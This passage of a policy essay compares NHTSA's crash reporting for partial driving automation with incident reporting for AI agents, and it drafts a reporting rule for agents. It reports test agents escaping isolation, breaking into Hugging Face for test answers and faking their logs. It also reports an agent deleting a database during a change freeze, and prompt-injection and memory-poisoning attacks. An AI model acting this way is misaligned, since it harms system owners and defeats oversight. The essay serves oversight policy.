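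Even a well-matched figure would measure the driver and the system together. A system that often makes dangerous mistakes can have a good record if its drivers usually correct them, and that record could get worse if the drivers became less attentive.

After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended in 2017 that NHTSA make companies report the miles people drive with automation on, but NHTSA never did. In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA wrote that the order is an early-warning system that isn't meant for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates a company. It asked Tesla for mileage in a July 2026 letter. Asking for mileage during investigations is enough for an agency looking for a defect in one company's cars, but it leaves car buyers and outside researchers without the figures they need to compare systems.

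### What companies can withhold from the public

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative, a written account of the crash. To withhold part of a narrative, a company brackets the text and sends NHTSA a separate request explaining why it is confidential. The text stays out of the public file until the agency's chief counsel decides on the request.

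NHTSA will not keep any other information about the crash confidential. Its order cites *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a 2019 US Supreme Court decision that held that business information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The order therefore states in advance that NHTSA gives no such assurance for the other items, which makes it harder for a company to object to their publication. NHTSA does remove personal information, including the last six digits of the vehicle identification number and the day of the crash. This protects the people involved but makes it harder to match a report with a police record.

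Some secrecy may be justified. A detailed narrative might describe what the car's software detected and when, which could help a competitor, and a company that expects publication may write less. NHTSA still sees the full text, so redaction shouldn't hinder its own search for defects. The agency told commenters in May 2026 that federal law prevents it from sharing the withheld text with anyone else, even state governments.

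Consumer Reports accepts that trade secrets may need protection but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever," be confidential. Its position is the stronger one for most of what a narrative contains, because a bystander or police officer could have recorded the car's speed, the lighting, and whether the vehicle ahead was moving. Withholding the operational design domain is harder to justify, since outsiders need it to tell whether crashes are happening in conditions the maker had ruled out.

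Readable narratives also let outsiders catch errors. The NTSB noticed that Ford had wrongly listed telematics as the source for one crash only because a sentence in the description contradicted it. If Ford had bracketed that sentence, a reader of the public file would have concluded that Ford's telematics had worked.

The order already tells companies to limit their confidentiality claims to specific protectable details. NHTSA could also reject any claim that covers basic facts about the road, the vehicles or the injuries, and publish how many narratives each company redacts. Neither step would require a company to reveal how its software works.

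### What the cars don't record

In principle, someone could estimate how many crashes a carmaker misses by sampling crashes from police files and checking how many the company had reported. But police often can't tell whether the automation was on. The NTSB found that without Ford's help, neither it nor the local police could have determined from the two cars' data that BlueCruise was in use. Even Ford had to get a special tool from a supplier to read the driver-monitoring data.

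Some of the data investigators needed was never saved. In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise module failed to record the crash. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but photographs and police video showed its hazard lights flashing afterward, and the NTSB never found out why the module failed. In Philadelphia, the same type of module worked but was designed to store only the last 2 seconds before impact, which was too short for investigators to tell whether another car had been blocking the driver's view of the stopped vehicles.

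Ford hadn't broken any rule. Nearly all new cars have an event data recorder, often called a black box, and US regulations specify what it must store if a car has one. The required data include basic measurements such as speed, but not whether a Level 2 system was on. In December 2024 NHTSA extended the required recording from 5 seconds to 20 and made it five times as frequent, but didn't require any data about automation. It had planned to propose that separately, but dropped the plan in 2025.

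The European Union goes further by requiring car recorders to store the status of safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. The rule has applied to new car models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. It doesn't name partial automation, but the NTSB points out that recording cruise control and automatic steering covers it in practice.

### The NTSB's two remedies

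In April 2026, the NTSB (2026) sent NHTSA two recommendations on crash data, both for new cars capable of Level 2 driving:

- **Automatic notice:** each car should have a telematics system that tells its maker about crashes that meet the order's reporting requirements.
- **Recording:** each car's event data recorder should store whether the automation was available, whether it was on or had refused to turn on, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults in it or in related systems such as emergency braking.

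Automatic notice would fix the incentive better than Consumer Reports' proposal, because carmakers could no longer avoid reports by leaving out the equipment. Much of the technology is already in use. According to Consumer Reports figures cited by the NTSB, 16 carmakers offer automatic crash notification on at least some of their 2024 US models, and the EU has required it since 2018. NHTSA would still have to decide whether owners could turn the system off. Ford's 911 Assist works only if the owner has switched it on and paired a phone, and it made no call in the San Antonio crash.

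Telematics would miss some crashes even if every car had it, as Tesla's record shows. If cars recorded what the automation was doing, an investigator who later heard of such a crash from the police or a lawyer could still check that record. The two measures would also make it possible to check police files against company reports and estimate how many crashes each company misses.

Neither new recommendation covers mileage. The NTSB's 2017 recommendation did, but the NTSB closed it and recorded NHTSA's action as unacceptable. If NHTSA adopted both new recommendations, the crash count would become much more reliable, but the public still couldn't calculate a crash rate from it.

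### What the order has achieved

The order has served its stated purpose fairly well. Of the 956 crashes in NHTSA's Autopilot review, 510 were reported under the order in about a year, from August 2022 to August 2023. The other 446 took more than four and a half years to accumulate. The 510 supported much the same conclusions as the earlier group and helped make the case for the Autopilot recall.

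NHTSA had less evidence on the 510 crashes. It relied mainly on Tesla's narratives, with video and data logs for some. Even so, it set aside 39% as irrelevant or unclear, about the same share as in the earlier group (40%). This suggests that brief company reports were good enough to sort most crashes into types.

Collisions with something in the car's path made up 32% of the earlier group but 13% of the crashes reported under the order, while losses of traction rose from 12% to 18%. NHTSA had opened the case because of crashes into emergency vehicles, so its earlier sample may have contained more frontal collisions than usual. Changes in Tesla's software could also explain some of the difference.

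None of this required a reliable crash rate. Investigators can look for a defect by checking how long a hazard was visible and whether the driver braked, and a repeated pattern is informative even if many similar crashes are missing from the data. NHTSA wrote that it did not rely on a simple comparison of Tesla's crash rate with other companies' rates. The order's cost is also modest. NHTSA estimates that each report takes about two hours and that the whole order, including reports on more highly automated vehicles, costs companies about $2.4 million a year in staff time.

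But NHTSA can find a pattern much more easily in the cars of a company that learns about most of its crashes. Suppose the agency needs reports of ten similar crashes before it suspects a defect. Maker A, which learns of 80% of its crashes, will have reported ten after about 13 have happened, while Maker B, which learns of 3%, will have reported ten only after about 333.

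## Incident reporting for AI agents

No government has issued anything for AI agents that resembles the Standing General Order. The EU and several US states require AI developers to report certain serious incidents, but they wrote these laws mainly for disasters. The laws usually don't require a company to tell anyone when its agent deletes a customer's database.

### The law in December 2026

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for hiring, education or migration, to report serious incidents. This duty formally took effect on August 2, 2026. But the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 27, postponed the main requirements for these systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The reporting duty may therefore have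 little to apply to before those dates.

The AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice sets out how its signatories will report them.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models. New York's governor signed the final version of RAISE on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws define a "critical safety incident" the same way, as does a similar Illinois law.

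| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Applies since August 2, 2026, with related rules postponed | Voluntary | In force since January 1, 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| Trigger | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Similar harms involving the model, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; certain deception of the developer | Same as California |
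| Reporter | Provider of the high-risk system | Developer of the model | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority or the EU's AI Office | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in urgent cases | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
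| Publication | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | Exempt from public-records requests; summary to the Legislature | Annual report by the new office |

The EU authority that receives an Article 73 report depends on who built the system and its underlying model. The amendments, adopted by the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament, make the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems built by the company that developed the underlying model or by another company in the same group. A startup that builds a hiring agent on another company's model would report to a national authority.

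Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that New York's 72-hour deadline also starts to run when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, whereas California requires a report only once one definitely has. New York's report can be very short. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists four items for it: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

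### What falls below the thresholds

These rules would cover almost none of the agent failures described so far. PocketOS and Jason Lemkin lost databases and Anuraag Gupta lost his files, but nobody died or was injured. In California and New York, a purely financial loss counts only if it exceeds $1 billion and results from a catastrophic risk. In the EU, a coding or office agent is generally not high-risk, so Article 73 wouldn't apply even if the loss were large. Article 73 could apply to an agent that screened job applicants and unlawfully rejected people because of their ethnicity.

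Article 73 also depends on harm, even when an attacker has taken control of an agent. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a vulnerability like the one in Microsoft's 365 Copilot falls outside the article unless somebody suffers one of the listed harms.

A much more serious event in July 2026 also fell below California's threshold, according to what an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents built on two of its models. The agents escaped the isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

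*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why this was at least arguable. With no death, injury or billion-dollar loss, the only possible trigger for mandatory reporting was deception. That trigger applies only if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Each condition is open to dispute. The main purpose of a report is to prompt an investigation, but a developer might need to investigate fully before it can decide whether a report is required.

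The EU code comes closest to covering such an attack, because it requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days.

California may lower its reporting threshold. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on November 18, recommends expanding incident reporting and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown. Neither proposal is law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI also wants a tougher version of SB 53, and that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

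Federal law has not displaced the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding them, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. States that didn't comply could lose federal broadband money, according to Government Technology. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and California officials were still applying SB 53 in August 2026. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September. SB 53 lets the state designate federal reporting rules as an alternative if they are roughly as strict or stricter, according to the text on CounselStack, a legal database.

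### Records that would reveal a cause

A short, plain statement can tell a regulator that an agent deleted something, but usually not why. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and its scaffolding.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular job, such as an ambiguous request, more access than the task needs, or a web page with planted instructions.
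- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice something, to understand it, to choose a sensible action or to carry it out. The term describes behavior and doesn't imply a humanlike mind.

Suppose the office manager's agent tells the cleaning company the wrong payment date. The agent may have overlooked the newest invoice, or found two invoices and treated the older one as current. Or the scaffolding may have cut off the search results before the newest invoice appeared. The email would look the same in every case, but the developer would need to fix a different problem in each.

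Public accounts rarely contain enough detail to settle such questions. When Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to the 365 Copilot vulnerability, they couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the attacker's commands for the user's or had recognized that they weren't the user's and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the text the model received, its written reasoning and its outputs. Even the written reasoning is imperfect evidence, because it doesn't always match how a model reached its answer.

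The paper therefore separates what a developer should report from what it should keep in case investigators ask for it. A report would include the exact version of the model and system, the tools involved, and redacted logs. The developer would keep the full logs, a history of changes to the system, and details such as how the agent gained access to each tool and the tool's state before and after.

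Many developers don't keep full logs for long. In 2025, Anthropic kept them for 30 days by default, or up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues would allow longer storage where incidents are more likely or more severe, such as when an agent can make purchases.

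Pustozerova and colleagues gathered the views of 23 experts on incidents in which someone attacks an agent. The experts wanted several further records, including everything the agent reads from or writes to its memory, because an attacker can plant something there that takes effect much later. Another is the identity the agent used for each tool call, which shows whether it was acting with a user's access or its own. They also distinguish the autonomy an agent had by design from the autonomy it had at the time of the incident. The Kiro case, in which an agent inherited an engineer's access, shows why both matter.

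The AI Act will require providers and users of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but it doesn't specify fields for tool calls, memory or delegation. The paper warns that six months may be too short to catch an attack set up gradually. Its list of records rests on expert judgment, and nobody has yet tested which of them investigators would need.

Logs also need protection from the agent. Mission Local reported that OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs during the events that led to the Hugging Face attack. A log is poor evidence if the agent can edit it, so the record should come from software outside the agent's control, such as the tool that received its requests.

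### What public databases can't show

Without mandatory reports, researchers rely on what people choose to publish. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 types of source for their Agent Incident Registry, found 602 candidate incidents, and merged duplicates, which left 487 records from 2022 to 2026. They then separated incidents that harmed somebody from those that only showed harm was possible.

| How the incident became public | Records | Harmed a real party |
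|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported by a researcher or company | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The 92 failures without an attacker are especially useful because tests often leave out such failures. InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 tests, covers only cases in which an attacker plants instructions. A developer could sell an agent that passes all of them and still deletes a database by mistake.

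The registry can't show how often agents fail. Actual harm occurred in 38% of the records, but that share depends largely on who publishes. If researchers added 100 demonstrations that harmed nobody, the share would fall to 31% without any agent becoming safer. The largest source is one security researcher's website, and companies with well-developed disclosure programs appear more often, much as Tesla dominates the crash reports.

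For the same reason, the registry is weak evidence about autonomy. Among generative AI agents that took an action, harm occurred in 54% of the records for fully autonomous systems but only 8% of those for agents that needed approval. This gap is weak support for approval prompts because all but two of the approval group's records are research demonstrations or reported vulnerabilities, which rarely harm anyone. Harm occurred in both of the other cases.

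Companies' own monitoring misses many problems too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The paper also finds no agreement on what reports are for, whether near misses count, or whether the same failure in many places is one incident or many. A regulator has to choose answers to these questions before researchers settle them all.

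### A draft rule for agents

The draft below adapts the vehicle order to agents that businesses use and to agents that developers use or test internally. The numbers are placeholders that a regulator would need to adjust.

| Element | Vehicle order, Level 2 | Draft for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A death, hospital treatment, a collision with a vulnerable road user, or an airbag | A death, hospital treatment, restored or lost live data, a leak that privacy law already makes reportable, an attempt to reverse at least $10,000 in payments, or entry into someone else's computer system without permission |
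| In use | System on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash | Agent took the harmful action, or changed the affected data, account or settings within the previous 30 days |
| Reporter | Companies NHTSA names | The company that supplies the finished agent |
| Deadline | 5 days from notice | 5 days from notice |
| Records | No duty to record the automation's status | Actions for 12 months, content for 30 days |
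| Exposure | Only if NHTSA asks during an investigation | Quarterly count of tasks in which the agent changed something |

### A trigger without an airbag

Airbag deployment works well as a trigger for reporting a crash because it happens at a physical threshold and nobody has to decide who was at fault. An agent's mistake rarely produces such a clear signal, but the cleanup often does. For example, a company that loses live data restores a backup, and one that pays the wrong supplier asks the bank to reverse the payment. Both actions leave records in software that the agent doesn't control.

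The trigger for unauthorized entry would have covered the Hugging Face attack without any argument about deception. Arnold and Llerena likewise argue that deception should be enough to require a report but never necessary. The draft leaves out deception because it is hard to observe. A law such as SB 53, ideally with fewer conditions, would therefore have to cover an agent that hides its actions without causing harm.

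Small losses stay below the threshold, so neither Operator's $31 egg purchase nor a wrong payment date in an email would need a report.

### When an agent counts as "in use"

A thirty-second window is long enough for most car crashes, but an agent may finish its work days before anyone notices the damage. A longer window would also include failures the agent didn't cause. Suppose an agent changes something in a company's database on half of all days, at random. If a disk then fails for unrelated reasons, there is about a 99% chance (1 − 0.5⁷) that the agent changed the database in the previous week, so a one-week window would make almost every database failure look like an agent incident.

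The draft therefore counts only changes to the specific data, account or settings that were harmed. With that restriction, the window can be 30 days without including many coincidental changes. As in the vehicle order, it doesn't matter whether the agent had stopped by the time of the harm, or whether a person had approved its actions. A regulator would want to know whether approval failed.

Code is harder to handle because it can fail months after an agent wrote it. Agents now write so much software that counting all of it would make a large share of ordinary bugs reportable. The draft counts code that the agent itself put into live use, but not code that a person reviewed and released, so it would miss some serious failures.

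### One incident, several companies

A carmaker usually knows which automation its cars contain. In the PocketOS case, PocketOS lost the data, another company supplied the coding agent, and others may have supplied the model and hosted the database. Each would have different evidence. PocketOS knew what it had lost, the agent's supplier could see the agent's instructions and tool calls, and the database host had a record of the deletion request.

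Under the draft, the supplier of the finished agent files the report because it knows the permission settings and can look for the same failure among its other customers. A business customer must tell the supplier within two days of discovering a trigger, while model developers and tool companies must provide their records when the supplier or regulator asks. Consumers can report but don't have to. A shared case number would let the regulator merge duplicates, which made up almost a fifth of the candidates for the Agent Incident Registry.

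A company that assembles its own agent from open-source parts counts as the supplier and reports directly. Very small companies would probably need an exemption, though they may be the least likely to have working backups.

### What to keep and what to report

Storing everything an agent reads for a year would be expensive and risky. The draft separates a record of actions from the content behind them.

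| Record | Keep for | Put in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Each tool call, with its time, its result and the identity used | 12 months | The calls that led to the harm |
| Permission settings, approvals and who gave them | 12 months | The setting, and whether anyone approved the harmful action |
| Versions of the model, scaffolding and tools | 12 months | All of them |
| Prompts, retrieved text, memory and reasoning | 30 days, or until the case closes if there is a trigger | A short extract without personal details |

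Saving the content only when a trigger occurs is similar to how a car's event data recorder works in a crash. But 30 days may be too short, as were the 2 seconds stored by the Philadelphia car's main BlueCruise module. If a customer discovers a deletion after six weeks, investigators will know what the agent did but may never learn what it had read beforehand.

### Counting use

The vehicle order doesn't require companies to report mileage. For agents, the equivalent of mileage could be the number of tasks in which the agent changed something, for example by deleting a file, sending a message or making a payment. Counting individual actions would be easier but misleading, because an agent can delete 1,000 records with one command or 1,000 commands. Suppliers would break the count down by type of change and permission setting, so that a regulator wouldn't compare an agent that drafts notes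 with one that moves money.

A rate also depends on how many incidents the supplier hears about. The draft would require large suppliers to ask a random sample of business customers each quarter whether they had experienced a reportable incident. If 20 customers in the sample say yes and the supplier already knew about 5 of those cases, it is learning of roughly a quarter of incidents. If it filed 40 reports that quarter, the true number is probably closer to 160. Twenty cases give only a rough estimate, but nothing comparable exists for Level 2 crashes.

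### The Replit deletion under the draft

Even if all four instruments above had been in force, none would have required Replit to report that its agent had deleted Jason Lemkin's database during a freeze on changes.

Under the draft, using the restore function would have been a reporting trigger, and the agent itself had deleted the affected data. Replit would have had to report because it supplied the agent. Its five days to report would have started no later than when its chief executive publicly responded to Lemkin. Even if Lemkin had quietly restored the data through Replit's software, the company could have detected the incident by matching the restoration with the agent's earlier command.

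The report would give the model's version, the commands, and the permission setting. Kumar and colleagues classify the agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each. An extract from the log would help explain why the agent ignored the freeze. If Lemkin's instruction was no longer in the text the model received, the scaffolding may have dropped it during a long session. If the instruction was still there, the model either misunderstood it or acted against it. Separating test data from live data would protect customers in all three cases, while better handling of long sessions would help only if the instruction had been dropped.

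The quarterly figures would show how many deletion tasks Replit's agents had run. One deletion in 50 million such tasks would worry a regulator less than one in 50,000, but either would justify keeping agents away from live data during a freeze.

### Private logs and trade secrets

Agent logs can reveal far more than crash data. The office manager's agent reads invoices, personal emails and perhaps a colleague's sick note. Removing names helps, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organizations had tried to anonymize. This risk is a good argument against sending full logs to a regulator by default, but a weaker one against keeping a record of actions, which many companies need anyway to investigate their own failures. Customers with a zero-retention agreement could keep that record themselves.

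Reports also create security risks. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who causes an incident to force a company to disclose confidential information. They propose publishing broad categories instead of written accounts. But written accounts help outsiders catch mistakes, as the NTSB did with one of Ford's crash reports. A reasonable compromise is to publish the categories with a short account of what happened, and hold back technical details of a vulnerability until the supplier has fixed it.

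Companies will also want to protect their system prompts and scaffolding code, which the public report doesn't need. But customers do need to know the model's version, the permission setting and the type of data lost to judge whether they face the same danger. California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from public-records requests altogether, which protects trade secrets but prevents outsiders from learning from the reports or spotting errors in them. Pustozerova and colleagues note that EU aviation rules, by contrast, make reporting mandatory but remove identifying details and protect the person who reports from punishment.

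### Too many reports, or too few

Suppose one supplier's agents change something in 100 million tasks a month, and 1 in 200,000 of those tasks leads to an event that must be reported. That supplier alone would file 6,000 reports a year, while NHTSA expects about 3,700 a year for all Level 2 systems. Few agencies could read so many carefully, and serious cases could be missed among reports of routine restorations.

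Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic and aggregated reports for less urgent events. Under the draft, a supplier could file one full report on a type of failure and then add later cases with the same cause to a quarterly count, unless somebody died or went to the hospital. This should considerably reduce the number of reports. It also gives the supplier a reason to classify a new problem as an old one, so the regulator would have to check a sample of the counted cases.

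Too few reports may be the bigger problem. A supplier could avoid learning about incidents by keeping no logs, offering no way to report problems, or leaving customers to store their own data. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar incentive in risk assessments: if only an assessment can trigger a duty to report, and no minimum standard applies, a company can benefit from doing a poor one. The draft's minimum records and customer survey make it harder for a supplier to remain unaware of incidents. The survey also lets a supplier that detects most of its incidents show why its count is high.

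### Faults the draft would inherit

A supplier that hosts its customers' databases, as Replit did, would still learn of more incidents than one whose agents run on customers' own computers, so it would file more reports and look worse in the news, as Tesla does. A careful reader could use the survey to correct for this, but most headlines would probably use the raw count. Customers also have reasons to stay quiet, since they could lose business by admitting that an agent deleted their records.

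The draft would miss harms that nobody cleans up, much as carmakers can miss crashes that don't set off an airbag. If an agent changes a few figures in a spreadsheet, there may be no restoration, refund or complaint, and the company might rely on the wrong figures for years. The draft also wouldn't have required anyone to tell the supplier about Gupta's lost files, because he was an individual trying out a product.

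The regulator's data would omit near misses, as the crash reports do. If a manager rejected a deletion that would have been disastrous, the data would not include it. Suppliers could easily count rejected requests, but people reject requests for many reasons, so the count would be a poor measure of how many disasters they had prevented.

Finally, the companies would still report their own products' failures. Under the draft, a regulator could request better records than NHTSA has for most Level 2 crashes, but a false or careless report could go uncorrected unless someone checked it against those records.

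## From incident report to investigation and remedy

An accurate incident report doesn't protect anyone until someone finds and fixes the fault. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation is the fullest public example of this process for a machine supervised by a human. The investigation took 28 months to lead to a recall, and the agency then doubted whether the recall had worked.

### The timeline

NHTSA had investigated Autopilot once before, after the Williston crash. It closed that case without seeking a recall but criticized Tesla's marketing, according to AgriNews (2023). In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to evaluate cars with Autopilot, and NHTSA (2020) addressed the recommendation in a letter that June. NHTSA opened a new case in 2021, after more Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. The opening date comes from Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, and most of the other dates come from NHTSA's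 *EA22002 Close Resume* (2024) and its May 2024 letter to Tesla.

| Date | Step | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| August 13, 2021 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation | |
| June 8, 2022 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis | 10 months |
| October 16, 2023 | NHTSA begins presenting its concerns to Tesla | 16 months |
| December 12, 2023 | Tesla files a recall of 2,031,220 cars | 8 weeks |
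| April 25, 2024 | NHTSA closes the case and opens a recall query, an inquiry into whether the remedy works | 4 months |
| May 6, 2024 | NHTSA sends Tesla 17 requests for information, due July 1 | 11 days |

RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, an unofficial list of the agency's cases, still showed the query as open in April 2026, and there is no sign that NHTSA has published a conclusion since. If the query is still open, NHTSA has spent longer checking the remedy than it spent on the investigation that led to it.

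The engineering analysis, in which NHTSA reviewed most of the 956 crashes, took the longest. The agency's defects office was also missing its own timeliness goals at the time, so the difficulty of the subject may not explain all of the delay. People were hurt in the meantime. In March 2023, a Model Y traveling at highway speed in North Carolina seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA included that crash in its Autopilot review and concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the child or made the crash less severe.

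### What made the inquiry possible

NHTSA would have had very few crashes to study if it had waited for complaints from vehicle owners. Of the 467 crashes that fell into its three main types, only 12 appeared in such complaints and 10 in carmakers' early-warning reports of deaths and injuries. The crash-reporting order and the news media accounted for 421. Some crashes came from more than one source.

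Federal law also lets NHTSA demand answers from automakers. In a May 2024 letter, NHTSA warned Tesla that it could face daily fines for an incomplete, inaccurate or late response, much like those for failing to report a crash. If Tesla withheld a document as legally privileged, it had to list the document and justify the claim. NHTSA used the same power to make Tesla's competitors describe how their systems worked and how the companies learned of crashes.

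The agency then tested cars itself. Its specialists in human factors, the study of how people use machines, compared Autopilot's controls with those of rival systems. They looked at how easily a driver could turn each system on, where it would run, what it could detect, and how it checked that the driver was engaged.

The comparison with other companies mattered because the United States has no standard for driver monitors, so NHTSA could not point to a rule that Tesla had broken. It could show that other companies had solved the same problem differently, and it called Tesla "an industry outlier". Comparing companies is a reasonable way to judge a design when there is no standard, but it would fail if every company had made the same mistake.

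### A recall without agreement

Tesla filed the recall but said in its defect notice that it did not agree with NHTSA's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024). Tesla conceded in the same notice that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", and NHTSA has since described its work as consistent with Tesla's conclusion.

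Both sides had reasons to settle. When a carmaker refuses to recall a defective vehicle, NHTSA convenes a panel to decide whether to force it, as E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* explains. That takes time, and the carmaker can go to court. A voluntary recall gets a remedy to drivers sooner, but the company proposes the remedy. Tesla's had five parts:

| Problem | Tesla's change |
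|---|---|
| Mode confusion | An optional setting that turns Autopilot on with one pull and cancels cruise control along with the steering |
| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks as the car approaches traffic controls there |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after Autopilot has shut itself off three or five times, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
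| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

None of these changes prevents a driver from turning on Autopilot on a road with cross traffic, as the drivers did in both fatal Florida crashes.

### Why NHTSA doubted the remedy

Because the remedy was a software update, the recall went faster than dealers could have replaced a part in each car. According to NHTSA, Tesla had counted about 90% of the cars, or 1.8 million, as remedied by May 1, 2024, less than five months after filing.

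By then, however, NHTSA also knew of the 20 crashes in updated cars. They fell into the three main types in almost the same proportions as the crashes before the recall. Similar proportions would be expected whether the remedy did nothing or reduced all three types equally.

NHTSA's test lab found more direct evidence. With the cabin camera covered, its testers could not identify any difference in when the old and new software began warning the driver. The result doesn't show how the update performs with a working camera, but some recalled cars don't have one.

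Tesla also kept changing the software. It altered the sensitivity of the new checks that follow activation, and it released two updates outside the recall, one to reduce crashes on wet roads and one to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes. NHTSA said in *RQ24009 Open Resume* (2024) that it would consider why Tesla had left such updates out of the recall. An update outside a recall can still make cars safer, but the company doesn't have to report how many cars have received it. Such an update also makes the recall harder to evaluate, because a later fall in crashes could be due to the recall or the update.

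NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, split between cars with and without the remedy, so that it could compare crash rates instead of counts. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted what share of crashes each part of the remedy would prevent. This is a good question to ask any company, because a prediction is hard to adjust after the results are known.

As with Autopilot, a software fix for Waymo's robotaxis has come into question. On November 17, 2025, Waymo finished updating all its affected cars to stay stopped for school buses with flashing red lights. A year later, NHTSA opened a recall query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update was complete. There may have been more incidents in the later period because Waymo's cars drove more miles or because people reported more of them, but the update did not end the problem.

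### The NTSB can only recommend

The NTSB investigates independently of NHTSA, the regulator, and criticizes it as readily as it does carmakers. It can subpoena evidence, but it has no regulatory authority and relies on persuasion, as BloombergQuint reported. Companies normally take part in investigations as "parties", which contribute technical expertise and agree to follow the NTSB's rules, but the agency can exclude them. In April 2018, it removed Tesla as a party to the Mountain View investigation after the company publicly released information about the crash.

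The status of the NTSB's recommendations shows how much it has achieved through persuasion. Most of the entries below come from its report on the two BlueCruise crashes.

| Year | Recommendation | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Limit systems to the conditions they were designed for | Six carmakers | Five acceptable replies; none from Tesla by October 2021 |
| 2017 | Define, record and report data on automation | Department of Transportation and NHTSA | Closed in 2026 as unacceptable and replaced |
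| 2020 | Set standards for driver monitors, then require monitors that meet them | NHTSA | Closed in 2026 as acceptable and replaced |
| 2020 | Help write those standards | SAE International | Closed in 2026 with no response received |
| 2026 | Require new Level 2 cars to record what the automation was doing | NHTSA | Open, with an unacceptable response |
| 2026 | Require better driver monitors in new Level 2 cars | NHTSA | Open, awaiting a response |

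The NTSB classed NHTSA's response as "acceptable" even though NHTSA had not done what the NTSB asked and still had no standard for driver monitors. The NTSB classed the response to its 2026 recommendation on recording data as unacceptable from the start, because that recommendation replaced earlier ones that the government had failed to carry out for nearly nine years.

Tesla did not respond to the NTSB's 2017 recommendations for at least four years. *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (Krisher, 2021) reported that Jennifer Homendy had written to Elon Musk about it. Ford is a more encouraging case. It did not receive the recommendations because it made no Level 2 cars in 2017, but BlueCruise's map and driver-monitoring camera are both in line with what the NTSB had asked of other carmakers. Ford may have chosen these features for its own reasons.

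In April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford, NHTSA and the Department of Transportation to respond to its recommendations within 90 days. Ford had already told CarPro, a car-buying site, that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That fairly describes a system that mostly worked as Ford designed it, but the NTSB had criticized the design. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Ford promised the recommendations "serious consideration" and that Homendy said the crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise. NHTSA decides whether the system has a legal defect, and it had three investigations of BlueCruise pending at the time.

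### Approval before sale

Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA checks afterward rather than approving cars before companies sell them. In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's certification of its driverless Cybercab after the company put the car into commercial service in Austin.

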